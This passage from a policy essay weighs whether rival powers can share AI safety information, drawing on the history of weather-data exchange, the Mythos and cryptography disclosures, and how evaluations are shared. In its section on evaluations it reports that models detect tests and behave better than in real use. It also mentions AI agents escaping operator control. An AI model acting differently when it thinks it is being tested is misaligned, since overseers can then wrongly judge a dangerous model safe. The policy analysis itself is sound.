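The game is also simpler than the real exchange. It has two players who need each other equally, whereas the WMO has 193 members, some of them upwind of others. In the game, sharing is all or nothing and one breach ends it for good, but countries resumed the exchange after both world wars. The game also assumes that a country gains nothing from its own giving, although Russia's experience in 2015 suggests that a country that sends its readings abroad can get back better forecasts of its own weather. If that benefit is larger than the cost of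 sending, *c* is negative, and a country that does not mind its rival's gain should share even if it expects no next round.

### The world wars

According to Edwards, almost all international exchange of weather data stopped during both world wars. In September 1914, the British journal *Symons's Meteorological Magazine* pointed out that readers could follow the approach of war in the gaps in Britain's daily weather report. The passage, which KevBrads1 (2014) copied onto a weather forum, lists observations missing from Vienna on 26 July, from St Petersburg on 27 July and from Berlin on 1 August. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, two days after the Vienna observations went missing.

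The warring countries still needed each other's data, perhaps more than before. After reports from Axis-held Europe stopped in the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park deciphered German weather messages and passed them to forecasters in Dunstable. Britain also lost its readings from the ocean because Allied ships kept radio silence, so the Admiralty eventually sent out two armed weather ships to collect them. The Met Office's *VE Day and the weather* recounts that German submarines sank both ships, killing 83 people.

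The way an enemy could use the data had changed. In the First World War, armies used weather data to plan attacks, especially with poison gas, according to Inventing Europe's *Top Secret Weather*. In the Second World War, bombers needed forecasts too. Giving an enemy better forecasts could now get a country's own people killed.

Wartime secrecy about the weather hurt both sides, but it probably hurt Germany more and so gave Britain a relative advantage. The Auckland Star's *Storm Secrets* (1939) told New Zealand readers that the Allies now knew much more about Germany's coming weather than the Germans did. An Allied newspaper had reason to be optimistic, but the claim is plausible, because Germany lay downwind of Britain and France and lost more when they stopped reporting. The denial experiments show the same pattern.

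Even allies stopped sharing weather data for a time. Washington and London halted their exchange earlier in the war for fear that the enemy would use the data, according to a history of the period by NOAA, the US weather agency. Presumably they worried that Germany would intercept the messages. An exchange between allies can therefore fail because of what a third country might learn from it.

These stoppages are the best evidence that a rival's gain from the data affects whether countries share it. Countries still needed the data, used the same instruments and codes, and had exchanged readings routinely for decades, yet they stopped almost at once. In 1962, Cuba and the United States were hostile but not at war, and they kept exchanging readings through the missile crisis.

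### Resolution 40 and the cost of data

The most serious peacetime threat to the exchange was a dispute over money that divided close allies. In the 1980s, governments began pressing their weather services to recover some of their costs by selling data. At the same time, private forecasting companies were growing, especially in the United States.

Neil Gordon, who represented New Zealand at the WMO, explained the problem to Eos with the example of France. France sent its observations to the United States for free, and American companies such as AccuWeather used them to make forecasts that they sold in France, in competition with the French weather service. Gordon recalled that the exchange had come close to shutting down.

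The WMO's members met in 1995 to settle the matter. John Zillman, an Australian who became the organisation's president in 1994, remembered the first two weeks as extremely tense. The members adopted Resolution 40, which divided weather data into two classes. They would exchange "essential" data, which every country needs to protect life and property, freely and without restriction. They could attach conditions to "additional" data, for example to stop foreign companies from using it to make products and selling them back to the country that supplied the data.

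The resolution kept the exchange going by reducing what countries had to share. They still gave the data everyone needed but could withhold the data that most helped their competitors. The game above doesn't allow this solution, because its players must share everything or nothing. Zillman says the near-collapse frightened members so much that they decided to leave the text alone, and they did for about two decades.

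Between 2019 and 2021 Sue Barrell, another Australian meteorologist, led a WMO group that reviewed the existing data policy. In October 2021 the members adopted a unified data policy that keeps the earlier division under new names. They must exchange "core" data and are encouraged to exchange "recommended" data, an arrangement much like the one they chose for their observing practices in 1955.

Commercial pressure has continued as companies launch their own weather satellites. The WMO cannot make them share any data. One company, Spire, sold data to the US government under contracts worth $23.6 million in 2022. Its general manager for weather, Michael Eilts, told Eos that the government may pass the data to researchers but not to Spire's commercial competitors. A company's worry about helping its rivals therefore restricts sharing even within one country.

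Tight budgets have also reduced the data shared, probably more than political disputes have since the Cold War. Russia, short of money, closed most of its balloon stations in the 1990s and halved its launches for a few months in 2015. In 2025, ECMWF's director-general, Florence Rabier, said that the Trump administration's cuts to America's weather agency had hindered the sharing of important observations (Space War, 2025).

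So sharing weather data is cheap only as long as a country would collect the data anyway. Ingleby and colleagues note that readings from remote islands are especially valuable to forecasters elsewhere because there are few others for hundreds of kilometres around. But a station there needs clean water, reliable power and usually an expensive machine to make hydrogen for its balloons. Nauru, in the Pacific, stopped its balloon launches in 2013 after 15 years. A small country like Nauru pays most of the cost of a station, while other countries get most of the benefit.

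### Russia after February 2022

Petteri Taalas, who then headed the WMO, told Eos that Russia stopped delivering its weather radar data two weeks before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Forecasters use radar to predict rain over the next few hours, and an army might want to hide that information. As in 1914, the gap in the weather data came before the fighting, so an unexplained halt in a routine exchange can be a warning.

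European institutions then began to cut Russia off, as Levinson reports in *West curbs Russia's access to weather data* (Reuters, 22 March 2022). EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, first stopped sending data from the European Union's own satellites to Russia and Belarus, on instructions from the European Commission. ECMWF stopped supplying data to Russia in mid-March, and the British Met Office stopped providing weather information for aviation. After a special meeting on 22 March, EUMETSAT's member states suspended the licences of all 21 Russian users. They also suspended the licences of users in Belarus and ended all data exchange and training with Roshydromet (EUMETSAT, 2022).

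The reasons for stopping differed. Weapons experts told Levinson that live wind data could help Russia plan a chemical or biological attack, because an army that releases gas needs to know where the wind will carry it. The Met Office also wanted to make sure that none of its data would help the invasion. But ECMWF said that it was following the spirit of the sanctions, and that its decision had nothing to do with how Russia used the data. A government may therefore stop sharing harmless data simply to punish the other side, which none of the five conditions covers.

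The exchange of basic data continued. Ukraine wrote to the WMO about its data sharing with Russia, but its members took no formal decision to limit it, and a Russian delegate attended the WMO's executive council in February 2023. EUMETSAT said it would keep providing essential data to users around the world under WMO rules, but its spokesman would not say whether this included Russians. Taalas said in 2023 that countries were still freely exchanging essential data, but that many other kinds had stopped. This split was close to the one that WMO members had drawn in 1995 for commercial reasons.

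This partial survival is some evidence that routine helps. To cut Russia off from its satellite data, EUMETSAT had to call a special meeting and make a decision. Stopping the exchange of essential data would have required the WMO's members to do the same, and they never did, so the exchange continued. Scientific cooperation in the Arctic, which depended much more on joint projects and personal contacts, largely stopped after the invasion. But essential data are also the data everyone most needs, so this case doesn't show how much routine contributed and how much need did.

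It is hard to tell how much the cuts hurt Russia. Three days after EUMETSAT's decision, Roshydromet's head, Igor Shumakov, said the cuts would have practically no effect on forecasts because Russia was using other satellites, mainly its own, according to Interfax's *Quality of weather forecasts in Russia hasn't changed* (2022). In February 2024, he told reporters that data from Western satellites had almost stopped arriving and would stop completely by the end of the year. He added that Russia's space agency had nearly made up the shortfall, according to TASS.

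Shumakov had a reason to play down the loss, and a data-denial experiment would be more reliable evidence than his statement. If he is even partly right, the cuts have made Russia less dependent on its neighbours' satellite data, and it would have less reason to offer anything in return for that data in future.

EUMETSAT (2020, updated June 2023) lists working agreements with both China and the United States and says that its agreement with Russia remained suspended. Russia lost its access after it started a war in Europe, but China and the West were still cooperating on weather satellites despite competing over technology.

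### The argument by analogy

The case for sharing AI safety information in the same way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The weather exchange lasted because it met the five conditions.
2. AI safety information meets them too.
3. Therefore rival blocs can share AI safety information.

The evidence for the first premise is uneven. The world wars strongly suggest that countries stop sharing when their rival's gain becomes a threat, and the closed balloon stations show that cost matters. The experiments establish that countries need each other's data, but the wars show that this need alone doesn't keep them sharing. The evidence about checking is much weaker. None of these breakdowns began with false data, which might mean that the checks work or that few countries had a reason to cheat. The Russian case only partly supports the idea that routine keeps countries sharing.

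The list may also be incomplete. Government agencies collect most weather data and can decide to share them freely, but private companies make most of the discoveries about advanced AI. Spire's contracts suggest this difference could matter a good deal. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone would be as vulnerable as the Cold Line, because no other members would keep it going after a quarrel.

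Even if the first premise is right, all five conditions may not be necessary. Rivals might share some information that fails one of them if the other reasons for sharing are strong enough. Sharing can also be partial. Resolution 40 saved the weather exchange by separating the data everyone needed from the data that gave competitors an advantage.

The second premise is more doubtful than the first, and it is too broad to be simply true or false. A rival might learn almost nothing about building a better AI agent from a notice that one has escaped its operator's control, but might gain a weapon from a description of a newly found way to attack computer networks. Anyone using the argument therefore needs to test the second premise separately for dangerous-capability findings, evaluation methods and results, and incident notices.

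## Findings of dangerous capabilities and what they give a rival

A dangerous-capability finding is the kind of AI safety information least like weather data, because a rival may be able to use it against the country that shared it. The threat depends on how much detail is shared. Suppose an American laboratory's new model finds a way into a database program that hospitals use in both the United States and China. The laboratory could tell Beijing only that its model can find flaws of this sort. It could also name the program, say where the flaw is, or hand over a working exploit. Chinese hospitals could do little if they knew only what the model can do. They could take precautions if they knew which program was affected, and the program's maker could repair the flaw if it knew where it was. Sharing the exploit as well would do little more to protect the hospitals but would make an attack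 a good deal easier.

### Four risks and a hazard

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Their list is meant for joint research, and they don't claim it is complete, but it also applies fairly well to sharing a finding.

Cooperation can advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. A laboratory that explains how it discovered its model's hacking skill may show others how to bring out the same skill in theirs. A state that hoped to be the only one with the capability then loses that advantage. Bucknall and colleagues add that this could be a reason not to do some research, even alone.

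Cooperation can also advance a rival's capabilities more than one's own, which is the problem of relative gain. An American account of a new hacking capability could help a Chinese laboratory that trails by months close part of the gap, while a Chinese account would probably save an American laboratory less time.

Some findings expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure to estimate the danger that AI hacking poses to it, and a joint study would give the rival that knowledge. Even a short warning can reveal some of it. If Washington told Beijing that a certain pump controller was unsafe and that American waterworks were urgently replacing it, Beijing would learn that American waterworks use it.

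Finally, cooperation gives a partner opportunities to do harm, for example by putting a backdoor (a hidden way in) into software that both sides use. When one side shares a finding, this risk falls mainly on the receiver. A program that a rival sends to demonstrate a flaw might also do harm, so a careful recipient would not run it on an important machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a wider category in *Information Hazards* (2011): risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea of a bomb powered by nuclear fission was enough to set physicists to work. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger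 that others could have found but had overlooked.

In the hospital example, the location of the flaw is a data hazard, and the news that a model can find such flaws is an idea hazard. Leaving out the details therefore makes a message safer but not harmless. Bostrom's notion of an information hazard also covers harm by unintended readers, such as a criminal who obtains a message between two governments. Hazardous information may still be worth sharing, since it may prevent more harm than it causes.

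### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, a programme that helps chosen organisations protect their systems against the attacks Mythos had made possible. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

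The refusal concerned the model, which is much more to give away than a finding about one flaw, because the model can keep finding flaws in American software as well as Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. They agree that access should stay off the agenda of government talks, though they accept that Chinese institutions could use the models for defence.

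China probably still got some protection from Glasswing. If a member finds a flaw in an operating system that both countries use, and the maker repairs it, users in Shanghai get the same update as users in Chicago. But members have little reason to examine software that only Chinese organisations use. Anthropic could in principle refuse a Chinese company access to the model and still tell it about a flaw in its product. Security researchers commonly report flaws to the maker, whatever its nationality.

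Every government learned from the announcement that a model could now do this kind of work. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the announcement was the turning point in the effort to restart US-China talks on AI risks. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later and agreed to a dialogue. Publicly sharing this idea hazard seems to have made the two governments more willing to talk, even though one of them could not use the model.

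The US government then put export controls on the models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. On 12 June the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. That limit shut out allies as well as China, so even within a bloc, a government may be reluctant to share the tool that produces the findings.

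### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two advances its researchers made with Mythos. One weakened a newly designed scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of a very common cipher. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use, so defenders could learn from them without attackers gaining a target.

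While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they promptly told the US government, then worked with it on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026).

Britain was next, or nearly next, to learn of the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that his agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). 祁, citing the Financial Times, reports that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle also received briefings.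 The public accounts do not show whether these companies heard before or after the British did.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, publicly urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. In its notice, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had heard the details and said that it could not yet share them all.

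This partial disclosure also caused problems. On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated papers about a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods, and many people confused them with the disclosure. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the price of Bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. 祁 reports that technology companies pressed the government to explain the threat, but one person familiar with the matter replied that the details could help attackers.

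According to the joint statement, which gave a little more detail, the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies still withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates could show how long Washington had known about the weaknesses, or how quickly a particular model had found them.

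China learned at least what the public learned. Its state news agency, 新华社, covered the two American statements the next day in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), citing the NSA's website. The public doesn't know whether Washington also told Beijing something in private. The joint statement names only the American government, even though Britain had heard through classified channels, so public silence about a message to Beijing is weak evidence that nobody sent one. Still, the order in which others heard makes a private warning to China seem unlikely.

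Even the public warning gave Beijing something useful. It said that algorithms now in use have weaknesses, that AI models can find them, and that certain newer standards do not share them. A Chinese team that had doubted whether such a search was worth the computing time now has less reason to. OpenAI apparently saw the search itself as a hazard. In November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, warned staff not to use internal models without permission on mathematical problems whose solution might break cryptography, 祁 reports. By 6 December the NSA was considering broad limits on such research at AI companies, according to 中新经纬's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic，AI加密研究，被美国国家安全局按下暂停键* (2026), which relays Reuters.

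The warning also gave everyone a remedy without revealing the flaw. A Chinese bank can move to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with its present system. This is harder with ordinary software, because a published fix tends to reveal the flaw. But the remedy may not suit China, which has its own national encryption standards. It is unclear from the American statements whether the weaknesses affect those standards. Beijing may also distrust American advice about cryptography. In 2014 the US standards institute withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built a backdoor into it.

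### When to tell a rival

Whether to tell a rival about a flaw comes down to a comparison. A government should tell if the harm avoided by the rival's repairs is greater than the harm the rival could do before the government's own repairs are finished, plus the value of keeping the secret. In symbols, it should tell if

*A* > *hT* + *S*

Here *A* is the harm avoided, *h* is the harm the rival could be expected to do each week with its new knowledge, *T* is the number of weeks until one's own side finishes its repairs, and *S* is the value of the secret, for example to spies who use the flaw.

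Washington may count repairs in China as a benefit out of concern for Chinese patients and bank customers, but self-interest alone can also justify doing so. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that criminals will find the flaw in the hospital database, attack Chinese hospitals that have not repaired it, and then use the captured machines against American targets, at a cost of 100 million dollars. Then *A* is 0.2 × 100 million, or 20 million dollars.

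On the other side, suppose China has a 10 per cent chance each week of using the flaw in an attack that costs the United States 40 million dollars, so *h* is 4 million. Suppose also that the secret is worth 3 million and that American hospitals install the repair within a week.

Another example is a weak encryption algorithm that the United States needs 60 weeks to replace. Because so many systems use it, we assume that China's repairs prevent five times as much harm as before. The other figures stay the same to isolate the effect of time. All the numbers are illustrative.

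| Millions of dollars | Software flaw | Encryption algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by the rival's repairs (*A*) | 20 | 100 |
| Harm the rival could do first (*hT*) | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 60 = 240 |
| Value of the secret (*S*) | 3 | 3 |
| Result | 20 > 7, so tell | 100 < 243, so wait |

The result for the software flaw depends on American hospitals installing the update quickly. If they took five weeks, the right-hand side would rise to 23 and the government should wait. Many organisations do take that long, so the month's delay in installing an update can matter more than the week between the flaw's discovery and the update's release.

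The result for the algorithm is a reason to delay telling China. *T* shrinks as the United States replaces the algorithm. With 24 weeks left, the right-hand side is 4 × 24 + 3 = 99, and telling becomes the better choice, provided that China still has as much to repair. On these numbers, the United States should tell China after 36 weeks.

That date depends heavily on how the replacement proceeds. The calculation above assumes that every American system stays exposed until the last day. If the systems are replaced at a steady rate instead, only *t*/60 of them are exposed when *t* weeks remain, and the harm still to come is 4 × (*t*/60) × (*t*/2), or *t*²/30. With 53 weeks left, this is about 94 million dollars. Adding the secret's 3 million gives 97 million, which is less than 100 million, so Washington should tell Beijing after only seven weeks. A government that wanted to delay could easily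 choose the assumption that gave a later date.

The actual timetables vary even more. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. US policy requires new equipment for national security systems to meet the new standards from January 2027, but older equipment may stay in use until the end of 2030, according to 凤凰网科技's *多家AI企业取得密码学新发现，美国国家安全局警告：构成“重大威胁”* (2026). Britain's final year for its most important systems is also 2030, although post-quantum methods already protect about 70 per cent of its internet traffic.

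Some of the harm also outlasts the repairs. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. Replacing the algorithm doesn't protect messages that a rival has already copied. For a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for 20 years, *T* is closer to 20 years than to 60 weeks. This is a strong reason to keep a cryptographic weakness from a rival that has been collecting messages.

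The value of the secret is probably the hardest to estimate. Three million dollars may be reasonable for a flaw in one database, but a weakness that let the NSA read a rival's messages could be worth far more, and the people best able to estimate its value are those who want to use it. The test also leaves out what a government might get in return. If telling Beijing about one flaw made it more likely to warn Washington about the next, that benefit should count on the left-hand side. After years of accusations on both sides, that chance is probably not very high.

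### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has told a rival how to make a dangerous technology safer. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s it shared basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Both countries gained if a rebellious officer or a thief could not set off a Soviet bomb, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. In December 1962 John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the American precautions at an arms-control conference in Michigan and urged the Soviet Union to take similar ones.

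The locks pass the disclosure test easily, because the harm avoided might be a nuclear war. The Soviet Union could not attack anyone with a lock, so *h* was close to zero, and the secret was worth little as long as the description stayed general. Safer weapons may tempt a government to spread them more widely or keep more of them ready to fire, but that risk looks small next to the danger of an unauthorised launch.

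In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that such transfers depend on the complexity of the technology as well as on a willing leader. A country can describe a simple device in a speech or a document, but sharing a complex one requires engineers to pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. The engineers may have to discuss the weapon as well as the lock, and governments allow these discussions only if scientists on both sides have built up enough trust to keep sensitive subjects out of them.

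Later cases fit this account quite well. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together for years on protecting Russian nuclear material. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began in the 1990s but collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese spying. The United States did not give China its more advanced locks. Politics explains part of the difference, since Russia in the 1990s was poor and, for a time, friendly, and the effect of politics is hard to separate from that of complexity.

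The comparison with AI works best for remedies. Like the early locks, advice to replace an algorithm can be explained in a sentence. Advice on how to stop a model from helping hackers may require engineers to discuss how the model works, which its owner wants to hide. A dangerous-capability finding without a remedy is even less like the locks, because it may show how to break a protection that both countries use.

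### Who learns of a software flaw first

Both governments already have rules for software flaws, and these rules shape what each could tell the other. The American rules are set out in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. The process applies when a federal agency knows of a flaw that the product's maker and the public don't know about. Officials from intelligence, defence and civilian agencies weigh whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. They consider how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, whether users would install a fix, and what spies or the police could gain by using it. These are much the same factors as in the disclosure test.

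If officials decide to disclose a flaw, an agency tells the maker, within seven working days where possible. Each year they reconsider any flaw they have kept secret. The charter requires them to consider American relations with other countries, but it has no procedure for warning a rival. A rival benefits only when the maker fixes a product that the rival also uses.

This procedure works poorly for a cryptographic weakness. The maker of a database program can write and distribute a fix, but no single company can fix an algorithm used in thousands of products. A report to everyone who would have to fix it would reach much of the industry, and probably the rival as well.

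China issued its rule in July 2021, and it took effect that September. Companies that make network products must report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering them. Researchers may tell a product's maker about a flaw, even if the maker is foreign, but they may not share an unpublished flaw with any other foreign organisation or person. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reports travel from the ministry's database to bodies connected with China's main civilian spy agency. This gives spies the opportunity to use the reported flaws, but it does not prove that they do.

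The main difference is that the American process governs what government agencies do with flaws they know about, while the Chinese rule governs companies and researchers. The Chinese government has published no comparable procedure for its own decisions. The American process leaves companies free to tell anyone they like. Under the Chinese rule, a laboratory whose model found a flaw in an American product could lawfully warn its maker, but not a testing body such as CAISI.

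The December findings make the American and Chinese systems look less different. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell their own government first and keep the details from foreigners. Chinese law would have required them to do much the same. If the NSA imposes the limits it is considering, American companies may have less choice next time.

### Flaws that both blocs share

American officials have serious reasons to keep findings from China. They cannot take a finding back once they have shared it. They also believe that Chinese companies already distil American models without permission, which gives them another reason not to share. Chan (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that China called the accusation unfounded and urged more cooperation. In the autumn, Britain's cyber agency judged it "highly likely" that China would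 frequently use AI in hacking operations by 2028. China's foreign ministry replied that AI hacking was a common challenge and asked for new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

Keeping a software flaw secret can leave both blocs exposed, because they run much of the same software. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that records what other programs do. Companies worldwide had built it into their products, often without keeping track of where. Chen told the American foundation whose volunteers maintain Log4j, and they wrote a repair that anyone could install, so a Chinese finding protected American hospitals and banks. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud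 business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

If Chen had told only the ministry, both American and Chinese users would have stayed exposed until someone repaired the program. A government can keep a flaw in common software secret from its rival only by leaving its own people exposed or by repairing their copies secretly. Secret repairs are feasible for a few military systems, but probably not for every hospital in the country.

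Criminals and other third parties make waiting riskier. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants. They wrote that AI is making sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). An attacker who takes over poorly defended computers in one country can use them against another. In the disclosure test, each new group able to find the flaw raises *A*, because the rival's repairs then protect against more people.

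People often add that the rival will find the flaw anyway, and there is some evidence for this. On 30 November researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese AI models with helping them find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had found different weaknesses, so this shows that Chinese models are useful for this work, but not that they could match the American discovery.

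The chance that a rival will find a flaw by itself is mainly a reason to hurry one's own repairs, and a weaker reason to tell the rival than it seems. If China already knows about the flaw, telling it does no further harm, but may do no further good either, since China can already repair its own systems. The chance that criminals will find the flaw is a better reason to tell the rival, because they could attack through systems the rival has not repaired.

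For this reason, the case for disclosure is much stronger for the hospital database than for the December weaknesses. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the December weaknesses, and said they would remain a matter for national security. If Whitehouse is right, the table's estimate of $100 million in avoided harm is on the high side, and Washington has more reason to wait.

With the database, the simplest option is to tell the maker and let the update reach both countries, which requires no agreement between governments. This is harder if the maker is Chinese, because the 2021 rule requires the company to inform the ministry within two days. An American who reports the flaw to the company is in effect reporting it to Beijing. If the fix takes a week to write, the Chinese government will know about the flaw for about five days before anyone can fix it.

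## Evaluation methods and evaluation results

A government that would not tell a rival about a software flaw might still explain how it tests whether a model can find one. An evaluation has several parts, and a government could share some and keep the rest secret.

### The parts of an evaluation

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, has most of these parts. It addresses the risk that a model could turn software flaws into working attacks. Its test questions use 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

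CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the American testing body ran ExploitBench on a Chinese model. CAISI ran the test with Inspect, a free software package from the British institute UK AISI. For elicitation, it used Z.ai's recommended settings and let the model reason at maximum length. The score is the share of 16 milestones, from crashing the program to taking full control of it, that a model reaches across all the flaws in the test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

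ExploitBench doesn't set a threshold for concern, a result at which someone ought to act. A government could add one, such as a model taking full control of V8 through at least one of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 never did this when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, while the best American models did it for 20 flaws on average.

| Part | What a rival learns from it |
|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Which dangers worry the other government and, if the scenario is detailed, how an attack might work |
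| Software | How to run tests efficiently, but almost nothing about any model |
| Test questions | Which knowledge the other government thinks dangerous, and what to train a model on |
| Elicitation technique | How to get better performance from its own models |
| Threshold | How much danger the other government accepts before it acts |
| Score | How capable a particular model is, and so who is ahead |

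Sharing software gives away the least, and a laboratory in Shanghai can already download Inspect. Sharing a threshold also reveals little about any model, although a developer who knows the threshold could aim to stay just below it. The test questions and the elicitation technique are the most useful to a rival, because it can apply them directly to its own models.

### Why evaluations are harder to share than protocols

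Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could work together more easily on protocols than on evaluations. Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly set down what everyone already knows, so writing one together needn't reveal anything new.

Elicitation can improve a model as well as measure it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction in a prompt and is now built into some reasoning models. CAISI saw a smaller effect with GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence.

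That prompt came from Z.ai, which had published it with the model. So a Chinese company had already shared an elicitation technique with an American government laboratory, without any agreement between their governments. General advice is also public. NAAIMES (2026), a guide by an international network of testing institutes, covers elicitation for outside evaluators. Publishing a technique is riskier when it brings out a hacking skill nobody knew the model had. Experts who advised the Frontier Model Forum could not agree on how much to publish. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests giving the public only a rough idea, such as the hours spent on elicitation, and keeping the details among trusted experts.

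A test of a dangerous skill is also useful for training a model in that skill. Someone who wants a model to be good at growing viruses needs to know whether each change to its training has helped, and a numerical test provides that feedback. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluations are unlikely to advance AI directly, but they accept that a hard test can encourage developers to aim for a better score.

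Training a model on a test's questions also makes its score a poor measure of its ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest how much this might matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, and by 36 points on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language. The two tests measure different skills, so GLM-5.2's training need not explain the whole difference. But if CAISI gave Beijing the PortBench questions, it could no longer rule out that any later Chinese model's score came partly from training on them.

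Finally, weapons-related tests can contain secrets. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, points out that a useful test of whether a model can help build a weapon may need correct answers about how to build one. A rival could learn from those answers, and even the choice of questions might reveal which step a government's weapons scientists consider hardest.

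Bucknall and colleagues make exceptions for tests of less sensitive matters, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Rivals could gain a good deal from each other here, since judging a model's answers in many languages takes native speakers. China has started work on a test that seems to be of this kind. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the test addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

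Another exception is research on whether tests are reliable. American models have for some time been able to detect tests, and may then behave better than in real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have nearly caught up within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Both governments would benefit from knowing how to deal with this, because either could wrongly conclude from a misleading test that a dangerous model is safe. Even this research needs some care, since a detailed account of how testers disguise a test could help a developer train a model to recognise it.

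Other researchers are more optimistic about sharing evaluations in general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk evaluations among the subjects on which competitors can safely cooperate, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, but they consider evaluations one of the harder subjects to cooperate on and recommend cooperating on only some kinds. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because some AI evaluations could help someone make a weapon, while a test of whether a wing will break would not.

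### A biological weapons test at four levels of disclosure

Suppose an American company wants to know whether its new model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. It recruits 60 biology students and gives them a laboratory task that requires similar skills but uses a harmless virus. Half may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. This is an uplift study, and the uplift is the difference in success rate between the groups. Fifteen of the 30 students with the model succeed, against six of the 30 without it, so the uplift is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. Suppose the American and Chinese governments have agreed to treat an uplift of 20 points or more as a cause for concern. All these numbers are invented.

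Washington could tell Beijing only that the test exists. This would have almost no downside, but it would also achieve almost nothing. It would show that Americans take the danger seriously, which Beijing already knows because several American companies have published commitments to run such tests.

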